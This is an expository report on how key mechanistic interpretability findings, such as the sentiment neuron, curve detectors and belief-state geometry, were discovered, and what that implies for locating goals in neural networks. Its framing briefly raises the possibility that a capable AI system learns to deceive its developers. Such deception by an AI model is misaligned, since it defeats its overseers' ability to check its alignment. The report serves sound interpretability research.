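# How the main results of mechanistic interpretability were found, and what that suggests for finding goals in neural networks

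## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's weights and activations to work out what it computes at each step. The weights are the numbers that training sets. An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network produces while it processes an input. On the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, who worked on the subject at Anthropic before moving to DeepMind, compared the task to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file. Training produces a network that does its job well, but no description of how it does it.

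The best-known results in mechanistic interpretability describe particular mechanisms, such as a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated phrase, a way of adding numbers around a clock face, and a record of the game board inside a network that was given only lists of moves. This report asks whether researchers knew what they were looking for when they found these mechanisms.

How researchers found the known mechanisms is evidence about how hard it will be to find goals in neural networks. One of Nanda's reasons for doing the work was that people may soon find it hard to tell whether a very capable system is aligned (roughly, does what its developers intend) or has learned to deceive them. Settling that by examining the network's internals would require finding its goals, and researchers have no agreed theory of what a goal in a network is. That may be a modest obstacle if people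 found the known mechanisms by looking closely, but it is a serious one if every discovery depended on somebody already having the right concept.

### The parts of a transformer, and the tools for examining it

Most of these results concern the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (Nanda's example has 50,000 of them). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so the vector at each position in the text is a running sum, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities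 for the next token.

The layers contain attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Some of its weights determine which positions it draws on, and others determine what it copies from them. Nanda illustrates this with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Earlier layers might mark the position of "Tower" as a famous landmark and as something in Paris, and mark the last position as one where a city should follow. A head can then match the landmark to the position that needs a city, and copy "in Paris" there without copying the word "Tower". A neuron works on one position at a time and outputs a number that depends non-linearly on the vector at that position.

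A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features more narrowly, as directions in the space of activations that correspond to interpretable concepts. A direction is a weighted combination of activations, and the further the activation vector extends along it, the more strongly the feature is present. Some features coincide with a single neuron, but many do not. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. The word "interpretable" in the review's definition matters for this report, because it excludes any direction that the network relies on but that matches no concept a person has.

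A circuit is a set of network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the term originally meant connections between features, and later work extended it to connections between the outputs of components such as attention heads. Under the broader definition, a researcher can find a circuit without knowing what passes between its parts.

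A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen variable from a network's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of those activations. Researchers have to choose the variable and supply labelled examples, so they need a guess about what to look for before they can build a probe. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the variable, but the network may not use it.

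That takes an intervention. Ablation means deleting an activation and seeing how the output changes. Patching means replacing it with the activation from a different input. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) mentions completing "Vienna is the capital of" as one of the standard tasks. To use patching on this task, a researcher first runs the network on the Vienna sentence and stores the activations, then runs it on a matching sentence about Rome, and then runs the Rome sentence again with one stored Vienna activation swapped in. If the score for "Austria" jumps, that activation carries information about which country is in question. The researcher can also put Rome activations into the Vienna run to see which ones spoil the answer. The two methods can give different results, because a part that is enough to produce the answer may have a backup, so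 replacing it alone may not spoil the answer.

Patching used to be slow because testing every connection took thousands of runs. A gradient-based approximation called edge attribution patching reduces this to two forward passes and one backward pass, so researchers can search a whole network without knowing where a mechanism is. But they still have to choose the pair of inputs, and choosing Vienna and Rome means guessing that the country is what matters.

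### Three guesses, made separately

Descriptions of the method do not help much in sorting discoveries into hypothesis-driven and bottom-up. In the textbook account of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), researchers propose internal variables, derive predictions from them and then intervene on the network to test the predictions. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) starts with taking the network apart, followed by description and then validation. Both are fair accounts of how the work fits together, but they leave open where the idea came from in any given case.

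A whole project is too large to fit into one category. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda separates exploration, when researchers often do not yet know what to ask, from understanding, when they have hypotheses they could write down and test. He adds that people return to exploration whenever a hypothesis turns out to be ill-posed or a result looks odd. *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, one of the field's central papers, mixes the two. The index of the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability work, describes the paper as exploring a hypothesis about what induction heads do, and in the next sentence as reporting a previously unknown phase change.

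It is more useful to ask exactly what someone had guessed. Someone can guess three things about a mechanism before looking: the variable (what the network represents), the encoding (how it stores that variable), and the algorithm (the steps by which it gets its answer).

An invented example shows the difference between a variable, its encoding and the algorithm that computes it. Suppose a small transformer reads the log of a bus route, with one token per stop giving the number of people who got on or off, and must predict whether the driver will have to turn passengers away at the next stop. The researchers expect it to represent the number of people aboard (the variable) as a quantity that grows along one direction (the encoding), and to compute that number by keeping a running tally from stop to stop (the algorithm).

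They train a linear probe for the passenger count and it does badly. A more flexible probe does well, so the network does encode the count. They then plot individual neurons against the count and see that the network stores it in bands, with one group of neurons responding only when the bus is nearly empty, another when it is around half full, and another when it is within a few seats of capacity. Patching shows that an attention head averages over all the earlier stops at once and some later neurons correct for the number of stops, so the network doesn't keep a running tally.

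These researchers only partly knew what they were looking for. They correctly predicted that the network would count passengers, but they were wrong about the encoding and the algorithm, and nobody expected the bands. In this report, a finding is hypothesis-driven if the researchers guessed the variable, the encoding or the algorithm before the observation and then tested that guess. It is bottom-up if the observations first suggested any of the three. The bus result is both, so the labels are informative only if we say which guess they apply to.

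"Before the observation" means before the experiment that tests the prediction, even if the prediction comes late in the project. The team thought of the bands only after seeing the plots. But if they then predicted that ablating the nearly-full neurons would ruin the network's answers on crowded buses and leave its other answers unchanged, that prediction still came before the ablation that tested it.

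An early guess can also pass its tests and still be wrong. Nanda gives an example from his own work in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025). Before his team had its key evidence about how a toy network worked, he came up with an algorithm based on representation theory, a branch of algebra, and felt very confident that it was right. Follow-up work found that the network was doing something else that also involved representation theory.

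### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have terms for part of this. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach distinguished the "context of discovery" from the "context of justification". According to Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, he wanted to separate how a theory actually came about from the reasoned account that someone can reconstruct afterwards. Most later writers use the distinction to separate conceiving an idea from establishing that the evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* says that Reichenbach's own version was more complicated, and that even in the usual version the two contexts can be ways of approaching the same idea rather than successive stages of work.

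A mechanism can therefore be very well justified even when its origin is obscure. The bands in the bus network are equally real whether the team deduced them in advance or noticed them on a plot. This makes it harder to learn from papers how results were found, because papers are written mainly to justify results.

The biologist Peter Medawar thought the conventional scientific paper was actively misleading about how the research was done. *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (Medawar, 1964) argues that the standard layout, with results first and their meaning held back for a discussion at the end, makes the researcher look like an empty vessel into which information pours. In Medawar's view, the work had started from an expectation, which determined what experiments people did and which observations they thought relevant. He did not accuse scientists of misreporting facts. *Revisiting "Is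 the scientific paper a fraud?"* (Howitt and Wilson, 2014) describes his target as a sanitized version of how scientists reach a conclusion.

Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, described the opposite distortion, which is presenting a hypothesis that came out of the results as though it had come before them. The name is short for "hypothesizing after the results are known." Kerr's survey data suggested that at least some forms of this were widespread and that researchers widely regarded them as improper. Since papers can misstate the order in either direction, the order of presentation is weak evidence of whether the hypothesis or the observation came first.

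Machine learning papers probably lean more towards Kerr's distortion than Medawar's. Medawar wanted the discussion moved to the front, and machine learning papers more or less do this by stating their claims in the abstract and introduction and supporting them in the rest of the paper. Nanda advises authors to reduce a project to between one and three claims, because readers will not remember more. He also suggests that, near the end of a project, researchers consider going back to run a more decisive experiment using what they have learned. This is good scientific practice, but it means that the cleanest test in a paper, which looks most like the starting point, may have been run last.

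The two contexts are not fully separable either, because a pattern that suggested a hypothesis cannot also be an independent test of it. Nanda therefore tells authors to keep track of which results they had before they formulated a claim and which came after. For exploratory work, he recommends distrusting any result that does not reach p < 0.001, rather than the usual 0.05, because researchers could have stumbled on a vast number of hypotheses.

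### Which records to trust

For reconstructing who expected what, some kinds of document are much better than others.

Dated notes and code are the best evidence of how a result was found, because whoever wrote them did not yet know how things would turn out. Even a file that plots the wrong quantity is good evidence of what its author believed at the time. Little of this material is public, but one example is the exploratory code Nanda wrote while examining a network trained on the board game Othello.

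First-hand accounts that researchers wrote afterwards come next, such as the narrative Nanda made from his Othello notes once he had his results. These accounts often include dead ends that a paper has no room for. But their authors already knew the answer when they wrote them, so hindsight can distort what they report. Once the bus team knows about the bands, for example, somebody will remember saying early on that the network might treat a full bus differently, and even an honest person may then mistake that passing remark for a prediction.

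Interviews rank lower because people speak from memory, often years later, and may be describing work they did not see. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Nanda why induction heads were the first thing the Anthropic team found. Nanda replied that he had joined after the discovery and could not really speak to "the historiography". He guessed that the mechanism is very useful to a language model and easy to spot on a plot. That is a sensible guess about why someone could find induction heads, but it is not evidence of what the people who found them had in mind.

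Papers are the least useful source on how a result was found, although they are the best source on whether a mechanism is real. Those with many authors are especially hard to interpret. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) lists 25 authors, and "we expected" from a group that size may describe one person's hunch or everyone's. The paper does state who contributed what, which at least narrows down whom to ask. Admissions of surprise in a paper deserve some weight, since they go against the wish to look far-sighted, but less than one might think, because surprising results are also more exciting to read about.

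None of these records covers the searches that failed. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* counts it as a form of HARKing when researchers leave out advance hypotheses that their results did not support. Nanda considers negative results on promising hypotheses a contribution to knowledge, but observes that many reviewers don't treat them as one. Suppose ten teams each guess at a variable, nine find nothing, and only the tenth publishes. The literature then contains only the successful guess, which makes guessing look as if it always works. Unguided looking has the same problem, perhaps worse, because someone who studies plots for a month and notices nothing doesn't even have a refuted hypothesis to write up. The published cases can show that a route to a discovery exists, but not how likely it is to succeed, which is what a person searching for goals would most want to know.

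## The view that looking closely is enough to begin

Some researchers think the way to start is to look at a network's neurons and weights. They think anyone who does this patiently will find structure that suggests hypotheses nobody would have written down beforehand. They don't claim that looking is enough on its own, and they go on to test what they find.

The best-known statement of the view is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by a team at OpenAI about its work on image classifiers. It compares interpretability to early microscopy. Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, a book of drawings of things he had seen through a microscope, contained the first picture of a cell, at a time when nobody had a theory of cells to test. The essay adds that microscopes had languished for around fifty years before Hooke's book came out. This fits the view less neatly, because people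 had the instrument all that time but made little of it until somebody thought small things were worth drawing.

Most interpretability work in 2020 aimed at a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues instead proposed seriously studying single neurons, and even single weights, and spending thousands of hours tracing how they connect. They expected the connections to be a mess, but report finding them orderly and often symmetrical, to the point where they could read an algorithm off the weights.

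The researchers started with some theory. "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" makes three claims, which it calls speculative: that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions, that weights join features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. This follows the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839 and got the third badly wrong (he thought that cells form much as crystals do). But the claims about networks are too general to predict any particular feature or what a given neuron responds to.

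Nanda expressed a similar view on AXRP, though he had a definite goal himself, which was to be able to tell whether a system is aligned. He described much of the field's work as an attempt to learn the basic rules of networks and what kinds of things form inside them, and said that it can be a mistake to be "too goal-directed" in basic science. He expected many results to be useful in ways he could not foresee.

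Nanda later turned this attitude into advice in *How I Think About My Research Process*. He writes that the only aim of the exploration stage is to gain information, and he advises researchers to run many quick experiments, plot the data in different ways, and change course if they have learned nothing new lately. A project can begin with a question as loose as what changes in a language model when developers fine-tune it for chat. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis when they are still exploring. Most of the work at this stage is finding the right question, which is then often easy to turn into a precise hypothesis.

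Exploration, as Nanda describes it, still requires a good deal of knowledge. He counts the ability to tell an interesting anomaly from a boring one as part of "research taste", which draws on a deep understanding of the domain. Nanda (2025) also warns in *My Research Process* that many research insights will be false by default.

### Experiments with no theory to test

The series of articles that *Zoom In* opened carried a notice, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, that readers should treat its contents as early-stage exploratory research. Philosophers of science had long been writing about exploratory research. According to Beauchemin and Staley, Friedrich Steinle, Richard Burian and Rose-Mary Sargent each independently introduced the term "exploratory experimentation" in the 1990s, largely to contrast such work with experiments that test a previously stated hypothesis.

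Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, used the term "exploratory experimentation" for experiments that aren't driven by a specific theory. He argued that people typically do them when they have no theory of the subject, or not even a set of concepts for describing it. Many of his cases come from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century research on electricity and magnetism, including work by Ampère and Faraday. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, identifies four features of the practice Steinle describes: the experimenter varies the conditions systematically, looks for "if this, then that" regularities, often has to revise old concepts or form new ones to state them, and tries to reduce the apparatus to only the parts needed to produce the effect.

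Burian described something very similar in the work of the biologist Jean Brachet, who studied nucleic acids from the late 1930s to the early 1950s. According to Elliott's account of the paper, Brachet's group varied the normal operations of cells and looked for correlations between the location and timing of nucleic acids and later changes in the cell.

The third of Elliott's features matters most for interpretability. If concepts can come out of experiments, a researcher who lacks the right concept can hope to acquire it by experimenting. Steinle's history gives some reason to think this happens.

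But people can explore while knowing what they are looking for. Elliott points out that in some of Steinle's own cases, the investigators had a fairly clear idea of the phenomenon they wanted, such as an electric current from a moving magnet. They didn't know the regularities that governed when and how it would appear. The same is true of one of the most famous discoveries about neural networks.

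### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and updated a list of 4,096 numbers as it went. Its only task was to predict the next byte. Training took a month and used no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

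They then used labelled examples to fit a linear classifier, which this report calls a linear probe, to the values of the 4,096 numbers at the end of each text. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the probe got 91.8% right. The previous best was 90.2%, from a combination of 30 models. Radford and colleagues fitted the probe with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and so pushes many of them to zero. They chose this penalty because it worked better when they had very few labelled examples.

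That choice led to the discovery. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) recounts that, while training the classifier, the researchers noticed that it used surprisingly few of the units. When they looked into why, they found a single unit that tracked sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, the distribution of its values had two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A simple cut-off on this unit's value classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme while the network generated text, the reviews mostly came out positive or negative to match.

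Radford and colleagues had guessed the variable before they found the sentiment unit. They set out to learn a representation of sentiment, chose Amazon reviews as the training text for that reason, and inspected the network using examples labelled for sentiment. So this was not quite a case of a concept appearing without anyone looking for it, though people often cite it as one. If another unit had tracked whether the reviewer bought the product as a gift, a classifier trained on those labels would have given them no reason to notice it.

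OpenAI says that the researchers were "very surprised" that the network had learned an interpretable feature. But they had a precedent, because Karpathy and colleagues had reported in 2015 that single units in similar networks tracked the position within a line or whether the text was inside quotation marks. Radford and colleagues describe their own unit as in many ways a scaled-up example of the same thing. They did not work out how the network computes the unit's value.

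The surprising idea that one unit held almost all the network's information about sentiment also needs some qualification. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the classifier without that unit and lost almost no accuracy. Accuracy on the Stanford sentences went from 91.76% to 91.87%, and on three other datasets it fell by between 0.5 and 0.7 points. With the unit alone, they got 88.52% on the Stanford sentences, about three points worse than with all the units. The gap was about as large on two of the other datasets, and small only on the IMDB reviews, where Radford and colleagues had got the idea. On the Stanford sentences, a hundred units chosen at random usually did better than the sentiment unit.

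So there is plenty of sentiment information elsewhere in the network. The L1 penalty that made this unit stand out also made the others easy to miss, because it favours one strong unit over many weak ones.

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs, though, not from the network while it was running, so we can't tell from their result whether the network relies on the unit when it generates text. The experiment with the fixed value is better evidence on that point. The unit is also not a fluke, since they got another sentiment unit, with its sign reversed, when they trained the network again, as Nvidia had in its own reproduction.

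They also found that "sentiment" may slightly overstate what the classifier was reading. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence cut the full classifier's accuracy on the Stanford set from 91.76% to 52.17%. The numbers at the end of a text seem to reflect the tone of the last few words more than the sentiment of the whole text. Radford and colleagues had themselves described the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment. The variable they had in mind was close enough to what the network was storing for them to find the unit, though it was not an exact match.

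### Curves, and a feature that nobody expected

*Zoom In* contains a better case for unguided looking, because the method did not require anyone to choose a variable. The team was studying InceptionV1, an image classifier. To find out what a neuron responds to, they could use feature visualization, which starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts it to make the neuron respond more strongly. They could also collect the photographs that excited the neuron most. Both techniques produce pictures for a person to look at, and neither needs labels.

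Some of the neurons Olah and colleagues describe respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. These curve detectors come in families whose members respond to the same curve at different angles, together covering the full circle. Olah and colleagues tested them in seven ways. Feature visualization produced images of curves, and the photographs that excited the neurons most also showed curves. The neurons responded to artificial images of curves too, but not to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated an image that excited one neuron, that neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next angle began to respond.

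The remaining tests used the weights. Each curve detector gets its input mainly from simpler line and curve detectors in an earlier layer. The positive weights from an early detector for the same angle lie along the shape of the curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for a curve at each point along it. Early detectors for the opposite angle inhibit it. The curve detectors in turn feed into neurons that detect circles, spirals and other things that contain curves. Finally, the team set the weights by hand according to this account, and the handmade neurons closely mimicked the originals.

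This is strong evidence that the neurons detect curves, but weak evidence that people can find things they had no concept of. Olah and colleagues say that a curve detector is the kind of feature one might guess at in advance, and researchers already believed that brains contain such cells. Three of the methods for testing the neurons (photographs that strongly excite them, artificial images, and plots of their response against angle) are classic methods in visual neuroscience. The acknowledgements also thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for impressing on the team in 2019 how much families of neurons matter. This doesn't prove that anyone predicted curve detectors before seeing them in InceptionV1, but it does mean that whoever saw them first already had the concept.

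High-low frequency detectors are neurons that respond when one side of the patch of image they cover has a high frequency and the other side has a low one. Frequency here means how quickly brightness varies from place to place, so gravel or fur has a high frequency and a clear sky has a low one. These detectors also come in families, with one member for each orientation. They seem to help the network find the edges of objects, especially when the background is out of focus and therefore smooth.

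Olah and colleagues write that they had not anticipated this feature and that the neurons confused them at first. Once they understood the feature, it looked simple and natural. The contribution note credits Ludwig Schubert with analysing the detectors in detail but does not name the person who first noticed them, so it is unclear who was surprised. Still, the team had no obvious reason to invent the confusion, and nothing in their three general claims suggested this feature. The finding is bottom-up because the observations suggested the variable.

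The same seven tests, with some adjustment, worked on the new detectors. Olah and colleagues also report seeing both kinds of detector in several other networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, although they call this evidence anecdotal. Some neuroscientists told them that high-low frequency detectors might also exist in brains. It would be unusual to find a feature in an artificial network first and then in an animal, and it would be good evidence that the team had not read the feature into the pictures.

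A year later OpenAI researchers reported multimodal neurons, which respond to one subject whether it appears in a photograph, a drawing or writing. They found them in CLIP, a system OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet to predict which of 32,768 snippets of text went with a given image. Fortune (2021) compared these neurons to a cell that neuroscientists had found in one person's brain. The cell seemed to stand for the actress Halle Berry, since it fired at pictures of her, at the sound of her name and at images from her best-known roles. CLIP could be trained without a list of subjects to recognise, so the particular neurons could be a surprise. But anyone who knew about the Halle Berry cell already had a concept of such a neuron, and in this respect the CLIP neurons are more like the curve detectors than the high-low frequency detectors.

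Looking closely also revealed the limits of studying single neurons. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the team found no subtle property that these have in common. Another neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The team had expected a purer car neuron in that layer, and interpreted this as superposition. This was another bottom-up finding, this time about how the network encodes features. Superposition makes it harder to understand a network neuron by neuron, which is part of the reason researchers later built sparse autoencoders. Nanda has since become more pessimistic about the larger project, and told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability, in which people deeply and reliably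 understand what an AI is thinking, is probably dead. One can accept that and still believe that exploration is the right way to start.

### Whether background knowledge counts as a guess

One objection is that nobody looks without prior knowledge and expectations. The people who found high-low frequency detectors knew what spatial frequency was, expected neurons to respond to something describable, and were used to grouping neurons into families by angle. Defenders of the bottom-up view can accept this and reply that background knowledge is not the same as a guess about a mechanism.

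Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, strengthens this reply by comparing two studies of yeast. In the 1980s Lynna Hereford's group wanted to know how a yeast cell regulates its histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. They already knew that histone levels rise and fall as the cell prepares to divide, so they measured the messenger RNA for histones at different times, using a technique that handles one kind of RNA at a time. Over about two decades, many groups doing such work found roughly 100 genes whose activity follows the cell's cycle. In 1998 Paul Spellman and colleagues used microarrays, which measure nearly all of a cell's messenger RNA at once. They took about 400,000 measurements and found some 800 such genes.

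Both groups relied on what Franklin calls the theoretical background, meaning general knowledge of cells, genes and how genes make proteins. Hereford's group also had a local theory, a set of beliefs about histones in particular. Spellman's group had no local theory and didn't need one, because they could measure everything and look for patterns afterwards. After that, they compared the 800 genes with one another and formed a hypothesis about why they behaved alike.

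Franklin argues that experimenting without a hypothesis makes sense when an instrument is efficient enough to take thousands of measurements with the effort of one. Without such an instrument, most of these experiments would be about as unproductive as playing the trumpet to tulips, the kind of crazy experiment that George Darwin, a son of Charles, reportedly thought people should occasionally try. By Franklin's standard, neural networks are ideal for exploration, because a researcher can record every activation on any input, as often as necessary.

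Measuring everything removes the need to guess where something is, but someone must still decide what counts as a pattern. Franklin's distinction can hide this limit, which the yeast example shows. Spellman's group did not know which genes they would find, but they had decided to look for genes that vary with the cell cycle, and their analysis picked out only those. In that respect, their survey resembles the search for sentiment more than the discovery of high-low frequency detectors.

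Colaço, in *Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation*, objects to how Franklin separates exploratory experiments from others. Scientists who explore the brain by stimulating it with magnetic pulses often have a theory of the very region they are working on, and they need it to decide whether and how to apply the technique. Colaço counts their experiments as exploratory because they are not trying to test that theory. On this view, whether an experiment is exploratory depends on how scientists use their beliefs, however specific those beliefs are.

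This version suits interpretability better than Franklin's. The *Zoom In* team knew a fair amount about InceptionV1 by the time they had made sense of the high-low frequency detectors, and it would be odd to say they stopped exploring once they had learned something. This version also helps explain why the reply about background knowledge works here. The team's knowledge of frequency and orientation helped them describe the neurons, but it did not imply that any neuron would compare the frequencies on two sides of a patch.

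Despite this reply, the background is still needed. Vision researchers had spent decades working out how to test what a cell responds to, and the team could borrow their methods. It also helped that the features were visual, because feature visualization produces a picture of what a neuron responds to, and a person confused by the picture can keep looking at it until they understand it. Someone looking for a goal inside a network has no comparable set of tests to borrow, and it is not clear what they would look at.

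## The view that a search needs a prior concept

Other researchers think that not knowing what to look for is the main obstacle throughout interpretability, not only in the search for goals. An older form of this view comes from the philosophy of science. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson imagined Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the sun come up together. Tycho believed that the sun goes round the earth, and Kepler believed that the earth goes round the sun. The same light reaches both men, but Hanson argued that Tycho sees the sun rise while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from it. He called observation "theory-laden" because he thought the difference lay in the seeing itself, rather than in an interpretation that each man adds afterwards.

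If Hanson is right, two people can look at the same plot of a network's activations and only one of them will see a mechanism in it. The discovery of high-low frequency detectors fits this fairly well, although the only concept the team needed was spatial frequency, which is much less than the theory-first view in interpretability requires.

The best-known defender of this view is the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he complains that interpretability researchers pick an easily measured structure, such as neurons or directions in activation space, and then treat it as the network's natural unit of representation. His slogan is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", where an ontology is a way of dividing a subject into things. If someone divides a network wrongly, the pieces will seem to mean several unrelated things at once, as with the neuron that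 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A poor choice of unit may therefore lead the researcher to conclude, mistakenly, that networks are hopelessly complicated.

Wentworth writes that discovering the right units takes effort and requires looking at the system. Looking at neurons also led the *Zoom In* team to doubt that neurons were the right unit. But Wentworth denies that a researcher can keep guessing at units and expect one of the guesses to hold up everywhere.

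He also thinks that knowing the units would be only half of what is needed. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he argues that researchers have to interpret a network's contents *as* something, so they need a mathematical account of the structures in the world that a network might represent. An ordinary English label isn't enough, because nobody can check exactly what it covers.

One of his examples shows how a slightly wrong concept can make a search fail. Engineers worry that a device leaks secrets by radio, so they make sure the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside the device. An adversary recovers the secrets anyway, using more complicated statistics that correlation does not capture. If the engineers had required zero mutual information, which covers every kind of statistical dependence, the adversary could have learned nothing.

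Wentworth uses a gas in a box to illustrate what the right theory might provide. Collisions between molecules quickly amplify any uncertainty about their motion. After a short time, only the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules help an observer predict its behavior. This follows from the physics of the gas, so it should hold for any observer, human or not. Wentworth calls a summary like these three quantities a natural abstraction. With enough results of this kind, a researcher could know what a network ought to represent before examining its internals.

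In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) he also argues from history that engineering by trial and error mostly works where a theory has already narrowed the search. He reads the early work on image classifiers this way too. As he recalls it, most people around 2014 assumed that networks were inscrutable, while Chris Olah had seen some systems biology and expected to find plenty of structure. This account is second-hand and partly a guess, and it fits poorly with *Zoom In*, where Olah's team says it had expected the connections between neurons to be a mess.

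The programme has had less success with experiments than with mathematics, and the best evidence for putting theory first comes from other people's work. Wentworth reported in 2022 that attempts to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, had basically failed, although a similar attempt on an image-generating network went well. *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions* quotes critics who thought that ordinary interpretability work was already making progress on one of the programme's main questions, and who weren't sure that the programme was much closer to major tests than it had been two years earlier. A commenter on the 2025 update objected that Wentworth jumps from a few examples to a general theory when he should generalise gradually from many, a criticism that goes back to Francis Bacon.

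### Belief states and a predicted fractal

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a theory of prediction to work out what a transformer should represent, then checked whether it did. The theory, computational mechanics, came out of the study of chaotic systems and describes what an observer must track to predict a sequence as well as possible.

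The sequences come from hidden Markov models. Such a model is always in one of several states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a next state, which may be the same one. Each combination of symbol and next state has a fixed probability that depends on the current state. The observer sees only the symbols.

In one of the paper's examples, a process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. Suppose an observer knows this rule but starts watching at an unknown point. If the first digit they see is a 1, there is a two-thirds chance that it was the fixed 1 and a one-third chance that it was the random digit. If the next digit is also a 1, they know the first was the fixed 1, because a 0 always follows the random digit. A belief state is the set of probabilities that the observer gives to the hidden states, here the positions in the cycle, at a given moment.

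If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the new belief after symbol *x* is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

This formula is Bayes' rule. Each entry of the table $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability that the model, starting in one state, emits *x* and moves to another. The bold 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing *x*, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

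A good predictor has to distinguish some beliefs even when they give the same odds for the next symbol. In the example, someone who has seen nothing and someone who has just seen 0 then 1 both give even odds on the next digit, but the second person also knows that a 0 and a 1 will follow that digit. Computational mechanics therefore implies that a network that predicts well should represent the whole belief state, even though training scores only its guess about the next symbol.

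Shai and colleagues used a model called Mess3 for the main experiment. It has three hidden states and the symbols A, B and C, and each state produces one of the symbols more often than the others. Because there are three states, every belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for complete ignorance.

*Why Would Belief-States Have A Fractal Structure* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2024) explains why the beliefs form a fractal in this triangle. Each symbol changes the belief by its own fixed rule. Every belief the observer reaches is therefore an earlier belief with the rule for A, B or C applied to it, so the full set of beliefs consists of three smaller, distorted copies of itself, one for each possible last symbol. Each copy contains three smaller copies, one for each possible symbol before that, and so on. Wentworth and Lorell compare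 this to the "chaos game", in which someone repeatedly moves a dot by one of three rules chosen at random and marks where it lands, and the marks gradually fill in a fractal.

Shai's team trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in Mess3 sequences. The residual stream at each position was a list of 64 numbers. For every possible input, they recorded these numbers and calculated the belief an ideal observer would hold. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that came closest to the three probabilities in that belief. When they plotted these sums, they got a slightly noisy version of the predicted fractal.

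Regression from 64 numbers is flexible enough that it could have imposed the shape on the data, so the team tested for this. It fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs, and the fractal still appeared in the other 80%. When it shuffled which target point went with which input, the regression sent everything to the centre of the triangle. The fractal was also absent early in training and emerged gradually.

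A second model, RRXOR, generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the true beliefs closely (R² of 0.95) and distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). This is good evidence that the network represents more information than it needs to predict the next symbol. But the team could not recover the beliefs from the last layer, or any other single layer, and had to combine the activations of all the layers. The theory allows this, since a network can discard distinctions that don't affect the next symbol just before its output, but it did not predict where in the network the beliefs would be found.

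The fractal makes the result look more remarkable than it is. A reader of Shai's earlier post about the experiment asked whether the finding was just that a linear probe can read off the probability of each hidden state, and someone replied that this was a fair summary. Wentworth and Lorell agree that any system that tracks the hidden state in a roughly Bayesian way will contain the fractal. Shai explained that the team chose Mess3 because beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal, which seemed hard to predict. The choice was reasonable, since the fine detail appears only if the network separates histories that differ slightly.

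This is a clear case of guessing the variable in advance. The theory provided a label for every input, so no one needed to browse through neurons. The guess about the encoding was less principled. Shai and colleagues expected a weighted sum to be enough, but the theory doesn't require it, and they mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without storing the beliefs linearly. They had no tested account of the algorithm, and say they did not check whether the network contains a circuit for Bayesian updating.

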